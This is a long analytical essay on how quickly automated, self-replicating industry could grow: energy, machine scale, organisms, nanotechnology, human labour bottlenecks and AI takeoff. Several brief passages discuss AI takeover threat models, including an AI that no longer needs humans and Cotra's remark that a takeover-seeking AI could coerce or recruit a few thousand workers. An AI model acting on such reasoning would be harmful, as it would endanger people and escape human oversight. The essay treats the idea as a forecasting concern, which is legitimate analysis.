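Supplying 18 TW through this grid, with storage and 1,000 km of transmission, would take about 680,000 square kilometres of film, roughly the area of Texas. Even if all the land on Earth were as sunny as the sites Binder assumes, fewer than eight further doublings would cover it. A grid that doubled every 18 months would cover it in about 12 years, and one that doubled every 16 days in about four months. Cities, farms and forests occupy much of that land, so people would have to stop the expansion earlier or move it to the sea or into space.

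Nuclear or fusion power would need less land, but it would add heat to the planet. Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, and reactors release energy stored in fuel, whereas solar panels mostly capture sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. Earth absorbs roughly 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight and radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Producing Davidson and Hadshar's robot budget of 10^16 watts in reactors would therefore raise that temperature by about 2%, or 5 to 6°C. At 18 TW, the same calculation gives about 0.01°C.

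## Why small machines and organisms copy themselves faster

Binder's solar film takes only days to generate the energy used to make it, mainly because it is so thin. Shrinking manufacturing machines could speed up the rest of industry too, because their tools would travel shorter distances.

### Shorter distances at the same speed

A machine N times smaller can copy itself about N times faster if its parts still move at the same speed. A robot hand moving at one metre a second crosses a one-metre bench in one second. At one-fifth scale the bench is 20 centimetres long, and a hand moving at the same speed crosses it in a fifth of a second. Cutting metal speeds up just as much. A part at one-fifth scale has 1/125 as much metal to remove. The cutting tool moves at the same speed but takes a cut one-fifth as deep and one-fifth as wide, so it removes metal at 1/25 of the full-size rate and finishes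 in a fifth of the time.

The smaller machine does not need stronger materials. Its parts have five times the acceleration but 1/125 the mass, so the forces on them are 1/25 as large. The metal that carries those forces also has 1/25 the cross-sectional area, so the stress on it is the same.

Small things also have more surface for their weight, which Davidson and Hadshar say helps them absorb materials faster. A layer of algae one micrometre thick weighs about a gram per square metre, a hundredth as much as Binder's film, so it needs far less sunlight to double. This advantage disappears when small things pile up. One reader of Davidson and Hadshar's essay pointed out that a heap of tiny machines can lose heat only through the outside of the heap, as a single large machine would.

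### Copying time and mass

Freitas and Merkle plotted copying time against mass for 126 species and nine artificial replicators, some of them only proposals. The masses span nearly 20 orders of magnitude. The trend line is

t = 1.78 × 10^7 × M^(1/4),

with t in seconds and M in kilograms. The table compares it with the times for four replicators.

| Replicator | Mass | Time on the trend line | Measured or proposed time |
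|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* bacterium | About 10^-15 kg | 53 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Lackner and Wendt's auxons (design) | 20 kg | 14 months | 5 months |
| NASA lunar factory (design) | 100 tons | 10 years | 1 year |
| Freitas's replicating space probe (design) | 443 tons | 15 years | 54 years |

Freitas and Merkle describe the three designs as close to the line, which is fair on a chart of this size. But the designs miss it by factors of three to ten, so the line is too imprecise to separate a one-year doubling time from a ten-year one. The designs are also weak evidence that machines follow the line. For example, NASA's one-year figure was only a trial value.

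The rule about shorter distances implies that copying time is proportional to length. Mass grows with the cube of length, so copying time should be proportional to M^(1/3) rather than the M^(1/4) seen in living things. Freitas and Merkle expected the 1/3 exponent for machines of a given design. They attribute the 1/4 exponent to the branching networks that carry supplies around a body, which machines need not have. The difference matters for very small machines. To cut its copying time from a year to a day, a one-metre machine would have to shrink to about 3 mm if the exponent is 1/3 and about 0.4 mm if it is 1/4.

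Copying time depends on more than size. A simple Lego robot on the chart copies itself much faster than its mass would suggest, and Freitas and Merkle list several other factors, including how many parts a replicator has and how raw its inputs are.

Freitas and Merkle also use the chart to explain why nobody sells self-replicating machines. If a machine shop takes between a month and a year to copy itself, growing it a millionfold takes about 20 doublings, or 2 to 20 years, and the investor ends up with an obsolete factory. A nanoscale replicator that copied itself in 1,000 seconds would need under six hours. (They say about two and a half days, ten times what their own figures imply.) This explains why an investor would not start from one machine, but the argument is weaker for an industry that is already large and needs only a few doublings.

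### What does not shrink well

In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman imagined a machine shop that would build a quarter-size copy of itself, which would build another a quarter of that size, and so on down to the scale of molecules. Materials would cost almost nothing, since a billion lathes at 1/4,000 scale contain less than 2% of the metal in one ordinary lathe. But Freitas and Merkle also quote his warning that each copy would be less precise than the last unless the operator restored its precision before building the next. He warned too that small parts would stick together, because the weak attraction between molecules matters more as things shrink.

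Engineers at the Japanese company Nippondenso ran into this kind of problem in 1994, when they built a working car 4.8 mm long. They had to assemble its 24 parts by hand, and it cost more than a full-size luxury car. When they added a tenth of a microgram of lubricant to the wheel bearings, the mechanism seized because the oil was too thick.

Heat is harder to contain at small sizes. An oven at one-fifth scale has five times as much surface for its volume, so it loses heat faster and needs proportionally more insulation. The essay *grey goo is unlikely* argues that microscopic replicators could not shape material by melting it, as most 3D printers do, because large temperature differences do not last over such short distances. Electric motors are another exception, because they have to take up a larger share of a small machine to do the same job.

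At small enough sizes, machines may no longer move as fast as larger ones. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside cells at up to 200 steps a second. Each step is about 8 billionths of a metre, so kinesin moves at less than two micrometres a second, several hundred thousand times slower than the robot hand. However, kinesin works in water, and dry machines might move faster.

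### The Autofac

Carl Feynman's Autofac would be small enough to copy itself quickly but large enough to avoid most of these problems. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* describes it as a metal shed about a metre on each side, weighing 50 kg. It contains a two-armed robot 30 cm tall, a computer-controlled mill and lathe, and a grinder that can also make ball bearings. Other tools wind motors, draw wire, roll sheet metal and harden steel. Most of the AI that runs them is in a data centre, connected by WiFi.

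To copy itself, the Autofac takes in a 60 kg package of steel castings, electronics and other parts. It builds an empty shed against its own back door and spends about a month making the contents. Of the 60 kg, 10 kg ends up as metal scrap and used lubricant.

Feynman starts from the estimate that one machinist would need a year to make the contents of a machine shop. The Autofac never rests, which divides the time by four, but its robot is clumsier than a person, which doubles it again. Its tools are one-fifth the usual size, which divides the time by five:

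1 year × 1/4 × 2 × 1/5 = 1/10 of a year, or about five weeks.

By the same reasoning, a full-size automated shop would take six months to copy itself, so most of the speedup comes from the small size. If the biological rule held instead, making the shop 125 times lighter would speed up copying only 3.3-fold, to eight weeks.

The starting figure is less certain than the scaling. If it were around five years instead of one, as one commenter guesses, the Autofac would double every six months. Feynman acknowledges that his estimate of five weeks may be too short if he has forgotten some machine that saves a lot of labour.

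An Autofac can make only small parts. To make large parts, it would build a bigger Autofac, which would build one bigger still. Since bigger Autofacs copy themselves more slowly, Feynman would do nearly all the copying at the smallest size and build the bigger machines at the end.

### What the Autofac has to import

By weight, the inputs are 92% steel, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else, including copper wire, grinding wheels, insulation and all the electronics. Feynman took these proportions from the American economy. The 2% looks low for this machine because small machines need relatively large motors, which need copper.

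Readers doubted that the imports would stay minor. One pointed out that even 1980s chips required a couple of dozen exotic, very pure chemicals, so the Autofacs would have to build a chemical industry before they could make chips. Another asked how much precision each generation would lose. Feynman answered that toolmakers learned to make precise tools from less precise ones between 1750 and 1840, and that every generation of Autofacs would apply a little of the same method.

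Electricity is probably a tighter limit than either. An Autofac uses 3 kilowatts continuously, or about 180 MJ for each kilogram of machine it makes. That is 14 times the energy needed to make the steel. Feynman proposes putting Autofacs on Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic, initially supplied with power, steel and parts from outside. After one year there would be a thousand. They would then build their own windmills and steel mill, and two years later there would be a billion. Together these would draw 3 terawatts, a sixth of the world's current energy use.

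Wind turbines of present designs could not multiply that fast. A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's essay cites a study of a Brazilian wind turbine that took about half a year to generate the energy used to make it. Autofacs that depended on such turbines could not double faster than about every four months, so growing from a thousand to a billion would take nearly seven years. Lighter turbines would shorten the doubling time, but a smaller machine shop would not. The five-week doubling time therefore applies only while the autofacs get their power from an outside source.

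### How fast organisms multiply

Organisms copy themselves faster than any of these machines would. The bacterial figures below come from Asimov Press's *Breaking the Speed Limit on Cell Division*, and the figures for flies and rats come from Davidson and Hadshar.

| Organism | Doubling time in good conditions | What it proves possible | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium | 9.4 minutes | Copying a complete cell in minutes | Build anything complex |
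| *E. coli* | 20 minutes | The same | The same |
| Fastest algae | About 2 hours | Fast copying on sunlight | Generate electricity or carry energy over distance |
| Duckweed | 1.3–4.5 days | The same for a visible plant | Move or handle objects |
| Fruit flies | Days | Fast copying of a body with a brain and senses | Lift much or follow instructions |
| Rats | About 6 weeks | The same for a stronger animal that learns | Make metals or chips |

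A bacterium's growth rate, like an economy's, depends on how long its productive machinery takes to reproduce itself. Ribosomes make all of a cell's proteins, including those in new ribosomes. A ribosome in *E. coli* contains about 7,500 amino acids, the building blocks of protein, and adds about 15 a second to the protein it is making, so it needs a little over eight minutes to make the protein for another ribosome. If ribosomes made nothing else, their number could double every six minutes.

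But ribosomes also have to make the rest of the cell's protein. A cell's proteins contain about a billion amino acids. Doubling that in 20 minutes takes nearly 40,000 ribosomes, whose own protein is only about 30% of the total. As in the two-industry economy, having to equip the rest of the system slows the doubling.

Laboratory bacteria, flies and rats all get prepared food, which saves them most of the work that industry has to do. The reader who raised the problem of heat estimated that industrial equipment takes about 100 MJ per kilogram to make and handles 1 to 10 watts per kilogram. At that rate, it would need between four months and three years to process as much energy as went into making it. An animal gets many of its building materials ready-made, so the reader estimated that it takes only about 1 MJ per kilogram to make. At the same power per kilogram, it would process that much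 energy in one to twelve days. These rough figures suggest that food, more than small size, could explain much of the gap between animals and factories.

Davidson replied that duckweed makes its own food from sunlight and still doubles in days. The reader partly accepted this but noted that duckweed takes carbon dioxide from the air and dissolved minerals from water. A factory has to break up rock and separate out the metals, which takes much more energy. Duckweed therefore shows that fast growth does not require ready-made food, but it is not evidence that anything could grow that fast on ore.

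### Whether evolution has found the limit

Davidson and Hadshar used organisms to put an upper bound on how fast machines could ever double. They rejected bacteria as too simple to rebuild an economy and chose fruit flies because flies have brains, though they noted that flies might also be too weak and limited. They concluded that the shortest possible doubling time was days or weeks.

In the discussion of the essay, a critic asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible design, since nobody thinks a cheetah's speed is the most a robot could reach. Davidson agreed that "upper bound" was wrong and said the estimate could err in either direction. Engineers might outdo evolution, but a machine able to rebuild the whole economy might have to be more complicated than a fly and slower to copy itself.

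Biology partly supports the critic. Asimov Press explains that evolution can only modify existing genes and cannot start again with a new design. Large animals also reproduce far more slowly than their tissue can grow. One widely used line of human cancer cells doubles every 17 hours in the laboratory, while people take decades to have and raise children. But *E. coli* seems to run its ribosomes at full capacity, so a much faster bacterium would need better ribosomes or fewer other proteins.

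Davidson's second possibility matters more for forecasts of the next few decades. Unlike a fly, which makes only more flies, an industry has to make steel, motors, chips and power lines, and no organism has made any of these.

### Combining organisms with machines

Some writers suggest combining organisms' ability to multiply with the abilities of machines. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* imagines a species with an inherited ability to build nuclear power stations and chip plants. The essay argues that storing the instructions would be easy because a gram of DNA can hold about 215 million gigabytes. A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's essay suggested that something like fruit flies could multiply and then combine into large animals that work as robots. If a thousand flies weighing a milligram each doubled in number every two days, after 100 days they would have enough mass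 for 10 billion robots of 100 kg each.

The multiplication is correct, but the flies would need food. They would add half a billion tonnes in the last two days. Even if a kilogram of grain produced a kilogram of flies, they would need as much grain as the world harvests in about two months.

Davidson knew of no case in which many animals merge into one, and pointed out that larger and more sophisticated organisms consistently take longer to reproduce. He also doubted that such creatures could adapt their work to what an economy needed. Defenders answered that AI could direct them remotely, so they would not have to think for themselves. Another critic objected that an AI able to design such an organism would be so capable that the speed of ordinary industry would hardly matter. Davidson still thought there was some chance that industry would skip robots and go straight to nanotechnology or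 small-scale biotechnology.

Even if the idea worked, its effect on growth could be small, because these creatures would replace only robots, which are already a minor cost in Binder's calculation. The mines, mills and power stations would still have to double.

### Nanotechnology

Drexler's proposed assembler would place atoms mechanically, one after another, to build stiff structures such as diamond, which would free it from biology's narrow choice of materials. *Nanofactory*, a page on Freitas and Merkle's website, credits Drexler's book *Nanosystems* (1992) with making the first case that this was feasible. The page lists four capabilities a diamond-building factory would need, beginning with diamond mechanosynthesis, the use of mechanical force to bond chosen atoms at chosen places.

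Critics have long argued that Drexler's designs treat molecules too much like parts of an ordinary machine. Molecules jostle constantly at room temperature, and living cells use that motion to assemble themselves. Defenders reply that cells use only a small fraction of possible designs, so an objection to one design does not rule out the rest.

Laboratory progress was slow for decades. A commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* recalled that Freitas and Merkle's work on diamond struggled and then gradually stopped because diamond surfaces were so hard to work with. The computational physicist titotal (2023) was still asking in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* whether the idea was a dead end.

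Researchers at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, with Freitas and Merkle among their co-authors, have since made mechanosynthesis work with carbon. They used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which brings a fine probe within atomic distances of a surface. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2026) identifies the old obstacle as having to control the arrangement of atoms on both the probe and the sample. The team solved this by fixing specially made molecules to a surface and using them as tools. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures* (2026), these molecules transferred pairs of carbon atoms to chosen sites on silicon. The researchers placed single pairs, arranged pairs in patterns, and built short carbon chains one bond at a time.

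The work is still far from producing a replicator. The experiments ran at 4 degrees above absolute zero (Future Timeline, 2026), and Biostasis's *Mechanosynthesis* says they do not amount to a molecular assembler. Speed is a large part of the gap. At one atom a second, Drexler's billion-atom assembler would take 32 years to copy itself, instead of 1,000 seconds.

A working assembler would also need the right elements nearby. *grey goo is unlikely* notes that a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria, even though iron is one of the most common elements in the Earth's crust. A microscopic machine made of something rarer would run short sooner unless larger machines brought it supplies.

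Binder adds that storing and moving energy still takes material when machines shrink. The strength of chemical bonds limits how much energy a kilogram of battery can hold, and a power line needs a certain amount of metal no matter how small the machines that make it are. A nanotechnological economy that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would therefore take weeks to double. If all its work happened next to its solar panels, the thickness of the panels would limit how fast it could double, and Binder cannot rule out energy production that doubles in several days.

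## Work that still needs people: repair, unwritten know-how and the last tasks

All these growth rates assume that the machines can work without people, but no major industry has ever run that way. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI-testing organisation METR, points out in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that farms have far more machinery than they did in the year 1000 but would still produce nothing without workers.

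Cotra says a sector reaches *adequacy* when its machines can first produce any output without people. It reaches *parity* when losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people, and *supremacy* when output would rise if the people left. Chess has already reached supremacy, because a human partner takes resources without improving play. The growth calculations start close to supremacy in every industry they include, since they assume that losing all human workers would barely reduce output.

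### Self-sufficient AI

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed a milestone near the other end of this scale, a self-sufficient AI population. She defines it as a set of AI systems, with their chips, power plants, factories and robots, that could keep making more copies of itself if every human suddenly died. For a while the AIs could multiply by making their software more efficient. After that they would need to mine quartz, make chips, build power stations and repair everything they already had. AIs that could run power stations don't meet the definition if people are still running them.

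The definition of self-sufficient AI requires full closure without people but sets no minimum speed. It would include AIs whose industry doubled every 50 years, but exclude an industry that doubled every year while people did 1% of the work. A forecast of self-sufficient AI is therefore only a rough guide to when fast growth could begin.

At the start of 2026, Cotra thought AI would more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years, and possibly within five. She told 80,000 Hours that by the early 2030s AI would probably outperform the best human experts at all remote work. It could then use human labour to build robots, and might take over every step of its own production within a year or two.

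Cotra and Lee debated this forecast in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars, puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at under 10%. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens. Six years earlier, he had watched Starship's delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee cannot say exactly why, though he suspects repairs and thin profits.

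### Hands and touch

Lee doubts that robot hands are good enough. Robots can dance, which is mostly a matter of physics, but picking something up without crushing it takes the right force. Human hands are full of touch sensors that help with this. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, summarised the roboticist Rodney Brooks as arguing that we lack even the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels, so an AI would have no data to learn from. Others answer that robots could make up for this with different kinds of sensors, as self-driving cars use lidar because their cameras are worse than eyes.

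Cotra thinks robots' brains limit them more than their bodies do. Binder offers some good evidence for this. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have used remote-controlled machines for surgery and underwater construction. Amputees farm and weld with a split hook, a cable-operated pair of rigid fingers with no sense of touch. Crude hands can evidently do skilled work when they are well controlled, though these cases don't show that they can do it as fast as human hands.

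Good robot hands are also expensive. In *Toward deep automation*, published in AI Prospects, Eric Drexler mentions one that cost €110,000 in 2022, including installation and support. A pair would make Binder's $30,000 robot nearly ten times as expensive. But the price matters less than whether any hand can do the work at all, because even if robots and computing both cost ten times as much, Binder's doubling time at current running hours rises only from 1.2 years to 2.1.

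Robot control is improving. In August 2026 Binder wrote that language models could already run robot arms and fly drones. Robots trained on recordings of people operating machines remotely could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Cotra would push back her forecast for robots if this kind of progress stopped over the next couple of years.

A robot that can do a job may still fail too often to be left alone. Suppose a robot tries to pack one part a minute and fails 4% of the time, or about 19 times in an eight-hour shift. If a person takes a minute to fix each failure, one person can look after at most 25 robots. The factory would no longer need most of its packing labour, but it would still need someone there.

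### Breakdowns

Lee worries at least as much about repair. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on one charge and need fixing after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Cotra asked whether we should simply extrapolate once everyone agrees that the robot bodies are good enough and production is doubling every year. Lee accepted this for manufacturing costs, which follow predictable curves, but not for reliability. He recalled that Waymo's self-driving taxi software handled 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, and that it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%.

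The earlier figures for American manufacturing show how often an automated industry could afford to replace failed robots. Three million robots at $30,000 each could supply all the sector's working hours. If each lasted a year, replacing them would cost $90 billion a year, or 3.5% of the sector's value added. The cost would rise to 42% of value added if each lasted a month, and to nearly twice value added if each lasted a week. At ten times the price, even robots that lasted a year would cost 35% of value added to replace.

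Repairs cost less than replacements. Repairing every robot once a week at $500 each time would cost about $78 billion a year, only 3% of value added. Industry could therefore grow quickly even if its robots broke down often, as long as other robots could repair them. If only people can repair them, each new batch of robots requires more human mechanics.

### Machines that do one thing

Drexler thinks that mass production mostly uses simple machines that each make one motion, so factories full of humanoids are the wrong picture. He imagines a product that takes 1,000 motions to make. A thousand general-purpose robots could each make whole products, or the product could pass along a chain of 1,000 single-motion devices. If each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and moves ten times as fast, the chain makes 1,000 times as much for the same money.

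In Drexler's account, AI speeds up this kind of manufacturing mainly by designing the special machines, which is now slow and expensive. Assembling a one-off machine still takes something like human hands and judgement. Drexler considers this among the hardest jobs to automate but also among the least important, because it is rare, and he is content to leave some of it to people.

However, a long chain of devices needs frequent attention. If each of 1,000 devices runs for a year between faults, one of them fails about every nine hours.

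Lee agrees that specialised machines are usually the better purchase, and this is partly why he expects people to remain necessary. A factory can buy a cheap, durable machine that does most of a job and hire someone to set the box of parts beside it. He expects automation to proceed this way until machines do 95–99% of the work and people do the carrying, unloading and repairs. The owner may see little reason to pay to automate those remaining tasks.

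### People with cameras and earpieces

Cotra suggested a weaker milestone, in which about a thousand people doing unskilled physical work keep an AI population going. They would wear cameras and earpieces, and the AI would tell them what to do. Davidson and Hadshar describe something similar as the first stage of an industrial explosion, though with a far larger workforce. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency if people were willing to do it, though he hopes they wouldn't be.

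He thought the number was far too low, though, even after Cotra explained that she meant thousands of people alongside millions of robots. He had earlier guessed tens of millions. The work is spread across the world. Somebody has to climb the telephone pole or get into the crawl space to connect a cable, and if a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1% of a job, that person has to be in Chile.

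Keeping one person on call at all hours takes 4.2 full-time workers, because a week has 168 hours and each person works about 40. If 100,000 sites each needed someone on call at all hours, they would need 420,000 people, even if each person had only a few minutes of work a day. Better robots would not reduce that number until sites could run with no one on call.

An industry that grows tenfold builds most of its sites new, so it could group them and design them for robots. Binder expects tools that attach directly to a robot's arm, so the robot doesn't have to grip a handle. Old mines and power lines would be harder to change, and copper has to be mined where the ore is. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She would like someone to work out the number properly and track it, partly because an AI attempting a takeover could more easily coerce or recruit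 a few thousand people than millions.

### What nobody has written down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and the textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault, and much of this is not in any textbook.

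Cotra replied that companies will train AI on what those workers know, because automating their jobs would be profitable. She added that AI may become good enough at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee questioned how much a chip plant would gain by replacing its staff if they aren't what limits its output. Cotra said the gain would come from being able to build more plants, since AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable, but thought that passing on the unwritten knowledge might be the main obstacle to building them.

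Collier raised a harder case, the thousands of minor inputs further up the supply chain whose production nobody has much incentive to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn those jobs at about the same time, as language models did with coding, conversation and essay writing.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that skills spread so easily. He argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that companies now improve it piece by piece, with an engineer sometimes spending a week on a training exercise to correct one failure. AI improved quickly at programming because the internet is full of actual programs, but for most other work the internet has descriptions and advice and no record of anyone doing the job. Learning more efficiently from data doesn't help if the data don't exist, so Reed concludes that AI will have to learn most jobs by doing them in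 the real economy. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made a similar argument in another exchange with Cotra, Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, saying that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations.

This is a strong argument against the idea that AI could run a chip plant using only what it learned in a data centre, but a weaker one against an industrial explosion that begins with people still at work. Lee's thought experiment removes every expert overnight, as the definition of self-sufficient AI requires, but a growing industry could keep its experts and have them teach the AI. Workers with cameras and earpieces would also create the missing record of how people do their jobs. Once one AI had learned a job, its developer could copy the skill to all the others.

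Gaining unwritten know-how through practice would still take time, especially in chip plants, where test runs last months. The need for this practice should therefore delay the first automated plant of each kind much more than the hundredth.

### One task in twenty

Binder argues that if some work resists automation for years, this would matter less than it seems, because people freed from other work could do it. If people must still do one task in 20, each unit of output needs a twentieth of the human labour it needs now. The same workforce could then support 20 times the output, which is 4.3 doublings. Binder expects AI to have taken over the last tasks by then.

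The argument assumes that everyone can do the remaining work and is willing to go where it is. If h is the share of work that still needs people and only a fraction a of the workforce can and will do it, output can grow by a factor of a/h before labour runs short.

| Share of work left to people (h) | Everyone can do it | A fifth of workers can | One worker in 20 can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20-fold | 4-fold | No growth |
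| 1% | 100-fold | 20-fold | 5-fold |
| 0.1% | 1,000-fold | 200-fold | 50-fold |

The first column is about right if the last 5% is unskilled carrying. But if it is maintaining chip-making machines, and only the people who do that now know how, industry cannot expand until more people have been trained. AI giving instructions through an earpiece would help by letting more people do skilled work, and higher pay would help too. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* observes that better automation can make the remaining human work more valuable, which would attract workers but also strengthen the incentive to automate it.

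Once labour runs short, industry can double only as fast as it can halve the human share of the work. Lee's Waymo example gives a rough idea of how long that takes. Going from 99% to 99.99% means cutting failures a hundredfold, or halving them 6.6 times. If that took Waymo the whole ten years, failures halved about every 18 months. An industry that reduced its need for people at the same pace could double every 18 months, which is slower than Binder's rate but still very fast by ordinary standards. However, this estimate rests on a single product, and some jobs may take much longer to automate.

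### Weak links

Economists often start instead by asking how much the remaining human tasks limit total output. In Jones and Tonetti's model, every task is essential, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. They set σ below 1, so output would stay finite, limited by the scarcest task, even if machines did all the other tasks in infinite amounts.

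With σ = 1/2, for example, the model's formula reduces to

1/Y = Σ sᵢ/yᵢ,

where Y is output relative to today, sᵢ is each task's share of today's costs, and yᵢ is how many times as much of that task the economy now does. If machines make half of all tasks unlimited and the rest stay as they are, output only doubles. If they make 95% unlimited, it rises 20-fold, and at 99% it rises 100-fold. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, accordingly writes that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of the weak links, which delays the large gains.

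In this example, output rises 20-fold without anyone changing jobs, because plentiful machine work partly makes up for scarce human work. With σ = 1/4, automating 95% of tasks would raise output only 2.7-fold. If tasks could not replace each other at all, output would not rise until the freed workers moved into the remaining jobs. Binder's argument covers this last case, so its 20-fold gain depends entirely on people being able to move.

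The two sides therefore disagree more about how soon machines will reach 95% or 99% than about the formula. Jones and Tonetti estimate this from history. In the version of their paper dated 29 March 2026, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the pattern of automation in American business since 1950. If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, when the last weak links disappear. They used ChatGPT's research tool to measure which tasks machines took over in the past, a step they call heroic. A larger difficulty is that no machine in their historical record could learn a new job from instructions, as AGI would.

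Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), written after a talk by Jones, argues that even Jones's fastest scenario is too slow. In that scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, which is several times the present rate and would double output every 5.7 years. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30%, enough to double output every 2.6 years, because he thinks automation will come earlier.

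Jones and Tonetti also model the whole economy, whereas Binder counts only physical output. A shortage of surgeons could hold down GDP while steel output doubled every year.

### Adoption and rules

Even if machines could do all the work, people might take years to start using them. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, places AI alongside electricity and the internet as a transformative but normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's use to spread much more slowly than its abilities improve. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that economists who expect slow growth often point to television and computers, which spread widely without raising growth in the leading economies above about 2% a year.

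Binder replies that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion without preventing it. Nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so a few more years make little difference to the forecast. Binder also expects companies to adopt AI workers more the way they hire skilled staff than the way they adopted trains or cars. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. The industry is not heavily regulated, it already automates its own research as fast as it can, and it could buy or build the suppliers that lag behind. Cotra's argument is more convincing for chip design than for mines and power stations, which need permits and local consent no matter who owns them.

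A one-time delay postpones the explosion without changing the growth rate. A delay that recurs with every new plant, such as negotiating with neighbours, slows growth as a construction lag does. A law requiring a person at every site would have the same effect as a task that machines cannot do.

Governments could also ban self-replicating industry. Binder argues that competition would make such bans fail. If one American state banned the robots, a neighbouring state would get the factories, and if the United States abstained, China might not. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. Companies would face similar pressure. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives only its author's views, argues that if people only slow a company down, its owners and managers will have a powerful incentive to step aside.

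Restraint may be easier at first than Binder suggests. A country ignoring a ban would need advanced chips and machine tools, some of which depend on very few firms, such as ASML. Governments that controlled those firms' exports could slow other countries, at least until those countries learned to make the equipment themselves.

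## How doubling times are used in arguments about AI takeoff

Forecasters care how fast industry could double mainly because of what might follow. Davidson and Hadshar list four consequences of a fast industrial explosion: research that needs new laboratories and equipment would speed up sooner, AI developers would get more chips and electricity, a country ahead in AI and robots could quickly come to dominate the others, and AI could overthrow humanity sooner. Each conclusion also depends on other premises, and some would hold at almost any doubling time.

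### Why industry would come second

Davidson and Hadshar argue that the industrial explosion would start after the intelligence explosion, mainly because they expect cognitive work to be easier to automate than physical work. Their argument would hold whether the number of robots took a month or ten years to double.

Their argument that it would also run more slowly does depend on doubling times. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), effective training compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) has recently doubled about every three months. The conclusion would be fairly safe if robots doubled every year, but in doubt if they doubled every five weeks, as Carl Feynman hopes his Autofac would.

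AI's lead over industry might also be temporary. A developer can run millions of copies of a new model at once only because the chips already exist. Once those chips are busy and software improvements run out, AI can grow only as fast as industry makes more chips.

### From factories back to chips

Forethought describes three feedback loops. AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or direct robots that build more chip plants. The figures below are Forethought's rough probabilities that each loop alone would make progress accelerate, leaving aside regulation and conflict.

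| What AI improves | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a model | 50% | 10^12-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to refit plants and make chips | 65% | 10^6-fold |
| Number of chips | Years to build plants | 80% | 10^5-fold, using energy available on Earth |

Chip production has the longest delay but the best chance of accelerating. If robots can do all the work, twice as many robots can build twice as many chip plants, so the growth rate at least stays constant. If the robots also improve, growth speeds up. This argument requires full closure and enough raw materials, but not a particular doubling time. The doubling time determines when the acceleration would become noticeable.

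A one-year doubling time would make little difference at first. If the stock of chips doubled every year and performance per dollar kept doubling every two years, total computing power would double about every eight months, compared with every ten months for the capacity of Nvidia's chips in early 2026. Automated chip production would matter more later, once AI had outgrown the suppliers it shares with other industries. Reaching the full 100,000-fold gain would take 16.6 doublings, or nearly 17 years at one a year.

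The researcher Carl Shulman made a related argument in *Carl Shulman*, a 2023 interview by Patel. Transistor density had grown by about 35% a year while the number of researchers grew by 7% a year, so each doubling of researchers came with four to five doublings of density. If AI does the research, one of those density doublings goes into overcoming diminishing returns and the others speed up the next round. Shulman added that any other necessary input could eventually become a bottleneck. A chip plant that takes three years to build is one such input.

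How much the speed of industry matters therefore depends on how far software can go alone. Forethought considers three scenarios fairly plausible:

- In a gradual scenario, neither software nor chip design can sustain acceleration, so AI progress continues at about its 2020–2024 pace until automated chip production speeds it up.
- In a bumpy scenario, software improves about a thousandfold and then slows, and further progress waits for chips.
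- In a rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to build chip plants much faster.

The doubling time of industry determines the speed of the gradual scenario and of the second half of the bumpy one. In the rapid scenario, AI far beyond human ability arrives before industry doubles. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* makes a similar distinction. Sceptics expect takeoff to last decades because limited computing power slows AI, while slow factories and regulation hold back automation, and each delays the other. Someone who thinks better algorithms can overcome the shortage of computing power can accept the sceptics' view of factories and still expect AI capability to take off quickly.

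### What a head start is worth

Binder's claim that a two-year head start means four times the production assumes two countries that start with equal industries and double every year. In general, if the leader starts h years earlier and both double every T years, then

leader's output / rival's output = 2^(h/T).

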